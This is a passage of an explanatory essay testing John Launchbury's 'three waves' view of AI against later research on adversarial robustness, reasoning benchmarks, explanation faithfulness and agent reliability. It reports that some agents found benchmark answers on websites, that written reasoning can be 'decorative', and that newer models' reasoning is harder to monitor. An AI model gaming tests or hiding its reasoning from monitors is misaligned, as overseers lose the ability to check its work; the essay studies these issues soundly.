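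Two years after Launchbury's talk, DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), giving the example of a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences protected against specific attacks that their designers had chosen in advance, and GARD was to develop defences against a broader range. Its researchers built Armory, a testbed for running defences against known attacks in repeatable conditions, and DARPA (2021) said that the programme was also developing an open software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. In March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the agency passed the resulting defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. GARD produced tools for testing and defending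 systems, but the robust accuracy figures show that it did not guarantee robustness.

### Do robust networks see as people do?

Prabhakar had said that these systems make mistakes that no human would. One might expect a robust network to make fewer of them, since it no longer changes its answer over differences that people cannot see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers.

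Reznik and colleagues took two classifiers at a time and used an image generator to search for pictures on which the two confidently disagreed. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". The search covered eight classes, and for each combination of classifiers and classes the researchers kept the three pictures that provoked the sharpest disagreement, 1,008 in all. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Because the pictures were selected to provoke disagreement, the results do not measure how often the classifiers err on ordinary pictures.

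On the pictures built to expose this weakness, each classifier matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority judgment of the other people who saw the same picture matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not just meaningless blurs. When people said they were certain, the majority of the others matched them about 93% of the time, while the classifiers still matched them only about half the time.

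The design explains part of the coin-toss result. The two classifiers being compared always disagree, and the person must choose one of their two labels, so each choice matches exactly one classifier and the average over all four must be 50%. But individual classifiers could have scored higher or lower. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do scored about 86% and its opponents scored correspondingly less, but none of the four actual classifiers stood out in this way.

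For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the 1,008 pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. Adversarial training only controls a network's answers to images very close to natural photographs. Many of these pictures are further from photographs than that, but people still largely agree on what they see in them.

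## Reasoning, explanation and reliability in later systems

Launchbury writes in the Technica Curiosa text that second-wave systems do not understand the context of their tasks and have "minimal capability to reason". He thinks that 50,000 or more examples is too many for learning to read handwriting, since a child may need only one or two. He also objects that these systems cannot give reasons for their answers. When one labels a picture as a cat, the only explanation available is that "cat" had the highest probability, whereas he wants one that mentions ears, paws and fur.

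His remedy is to give the system a model of how the data came about, such as the model of hand movements in his handwriting example. When a new mark arrives, the system works out how well the strokes for each digit would account for it. Launchbury gives no formula, but a standard way to write this is

P(digit | mark) ∝ P(mark | strokes for that digit) × P(digit)

The left side is the probability of a digit given the mark on the page. The right side contains the probability that the digit's strokes would leave that mark and the probability of the digit in general. An ordinary classifier learns the left side directly, so it needs examples of many of the ways people write a 4. The stroke model covers much of that variation in advance because it describes how slanted or hurried writing changes the mark. It also provides a reason for classifying a mark as a 9, which is that a loop and a downstroke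 would produce it.

People still have to supply the knowledge of how hands move. Launchbury expects third-wave systems to learn the structure of such models over time, but admits that this will take a lot of work. His comparison with a child is a little unfair, since a child has spent years looking at and handling things before first writing a 4.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, get by with few examples in a different way. They first learn to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. A user can then type two or three worked examples of an unfamiliar task into the prompt, such as customer complaints sorted by a company's private codes, and the model will often sort the next complaint correctly without any change to its parameters. Launchbury's figure of 50,000 examples therefore no longer holds for each new task, though it is far too low for the training as a whole,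 which uses more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Like the stroke model in his example, that general training supplies knowledge before the user gives any examples.

### Research problems

Launchbury's claim about reasoning has held up least well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, without hints, on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. The agents were language models with tools for tasks such as running code and searching the web. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Without web access, it got 46 right.

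One problem is to calculate a quantity from black hole theory that an earlier paper had calculated in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care at points where they are ill-behaved. This took one of the paper's own authors about a day. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. This mistake is close to what Launchbury meant by having no grasp of context, but Astra did not make it.

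Astra failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

Chandra and colleagues take the high score without web access as a sign that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. But memory alone would not have been enough, because the problems required adapting known methods to new cases. In their experience, agents are poor at the earlier work of choosing interesting problems, and at switching to an easier but equally interesting one when the first proves too hard. They present this as an impression, not a measurement.

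AI agents have also solved open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues cite one called the "dying percolation conjecture". It concerns an infinite grid of points in which each link between neighbours is opened at random with probability *p*. An infinite cluster of open links appears when *p* is above a critical value, but not when it is below. The theorem is that no infinite cluster exists exactly at the critical value, in any number of dimensions from two upwards. The proof has a version that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify step by step.

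A proof of this kind removes most of Launchbury's worry about unreliability. It doesn't matter how often the language model makes mistakes if the checker rejects every faulty step. The checker works by hand-written rules, like a first-wave system, and Launchbury ended his talk by calling for combining the first two waves. But the method needs a precise statement to prove, and Launchbury had pointed out that nobody has one for tasks such as face recognition.

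### Which wave do language models belong to?

Language models are second-wave systems in how they are built. Training adjusts their parameters to fit statistical patterns in data, much as it does for image classifiers, although developers now also train them by rewarding correct solutions. If the second wave is defined by this construction, Launchbury was wrong to treat weak reasoning as one of its characteristics, even if the description fitted the systems of 2017 well.

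Saying that a system which reasons this well is no longer second-wave would make the claim true by definition, and the claim would then not help predict what the next system trained on data will be unable to do. Language models also don't clearly match Launchbury's third wave. They can write down an explicit model of a physical system and calculate with it, as Astra did, but it is much less clear whether they rely on anything similar when they recognise a cat.

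Launchbury returned to the question in a 2023 talk called "The Trajectory of AI". In the abstract on Galois' page *John Launchbury*, he writes that "ChatGPT and friends have burst on the scene" and that people make "many crazy claims" about them. He offers the three waves, which he dates to 2015, as a way to understand language models and discuss how to use them. He does not assign language models to a wave in the abstract or revise his earlier statements about reasoning there.

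### Reasons that people can read

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which Gunning managed, started in 2017 and ran for about four years. It aimed to produce systems that could explain their decisions without losing much accuracy, so that users would know when to trust them. Some teams highlighted the parts of a picture that had most influenced the answer. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, and that explanations helped most when the system was wrong. They also found that the effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse, and that no single method suited every purpose.

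One objection to Launchbury's demand is that people cannot explain their own perception either. A person recognises a cat in a fraction of a second, with no access to the brain processing involved, and cites the ears and fur only afterwards, as a justification. Fei-Fei Li's recollection that hand-written descriptions of cats failed supports this, since a list of features was evidently not enough to recognise a cat. The accurate explanation of a second-wave system's answer, that "cat" scored highest, may be no worse than the explanation a person would give.

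Still, a stated reason can be useful without being a true history of the decision. Suppose a model turns down a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. If the reason is any good, the model should decide differently when the income is higher and everything else is the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea as a test. A second model tries to predict the first one's answers to altered questions, with and without seeing its explanation, and the explanation's value is

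gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The paper concludes that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour. By this standard, a language model can already do what Launchbury asked of the third wave, at least some of the time.

A stricter test is whether the stated reasons produced the answer. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an experiment on 16 models. The researchers removed one step of the written reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed, and also gave the model a single step alone to see whether it could recover the answer. With OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, and a single step was almost never enough. On the sixth task, medical questions, removing a step changed the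 answer only 24% of the time. Most general-purpose models gave the same answer whichever step was missing, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative".

That word is a bit too strong for what the experiment measures. A model may have worked through a step internally and then reported it accurately, so removing the written version would change nothing. Also, one of the tasks was judging whether a text is positive or negative, which hardly needs steps.

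Newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Astra did best on the physics problems, but its written reasoning is less useful to an observer. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without one, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). The paper lists five things that developers should report, including whether the reasoning is readable and whether it matches the computation the model performed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each reported some but not all of these. Most of the figures come from the companies' own tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

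The alternative is to look inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent and how they lead to its output. Anthropic's team long hoped to explain whole networks this way, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that it now concentrates on safety work likely to pay off within about 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

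Researchers have struggled to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but they have had more success translating parts of its internal activity into words. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its own internal numbers into readable text, and has found internal content that never appears in the model's output. Monitors based on such tools already run on Anthropic's products, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Launchbury's complaint about explanation has therefore held up better than his complaint about reasoning. Systems now give reasons fluently, but there is not yet a general way to check whether those reasons actually produced their answers.

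### Running the same task five times

None of this settles Launchbury's central claim that second-wave systems are individually unreliable. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per problem in each condition, so their results cannot show whether Astra would solve the same 49 problems again.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a study of failures in ordinary use, without an attacker. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks whose official answers had passed checking. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random sampling where the model allowed it, so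 most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on the servers. In further runs, they rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

Their measure of outcome consistency is

*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*pₜ* − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *pₜ* is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 1/4, when *p* is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0.

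Suppose one agent always solves the same 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten. A second agent solves every task 90% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has (0.8)², or 0.64. The second agent has no fixed set of bad tasks that its owner could give to someone else, and on any given task its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9 to the power 5, or 59%. (Five attempts per task would make the second agent look slightly better than it is, with an average score of about 0.71, because some tasks would go right all five times by luck.)

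Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores for all 15 agents, and three of them show the pattern. Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
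|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The least accurate agent is nearly as consistent as the most accurate one because it fails so consistently. Luck can also play a larger part than a score of 0.85 suggests. An agent with 80% accuracy could reach that score by always solving 72.5% of the tasks, always failing 12.5% and having an even chance of solving each of the remaining 15%. More than a third of its failures would then be on tasks it might have solved on another attempt.

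Repeatable failures would be less of a problem if the agent were less confident when it failed, but the most accurate agent's confidence barely separates its successes from its failures. Good calibration does not fix this, because an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet its owner cannot use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

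Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Newer models also broke the rules of the customer service job less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but they had more trouble with rephrased instructions. On the dashboard, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy when the wording changed but the meaning did not. Consistency and discrimination improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

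This is better evidence for Launchbury than any of his own examples, since nobody was trying to trick the agents. It does not show that learning from data makes unreliability inevitable. Rabanser and colleagues tested only two sets of tasks, with one set of supporting software for each, and used a language model to judge rule violations. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that agents are so far from perfect accuracy that the other measures are still needed.

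Since the first version, the team has also corrected its consistency formula, which gave a task 0 unless all five attempts had the same result. A task with four successes therefore scored 0 instead of 0.36. The team also blocked the sites where some agents had been finding GAIA's answers.

The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They are clearly more accurate than the models before them, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. GPT-6 Astra has not been given these tests.
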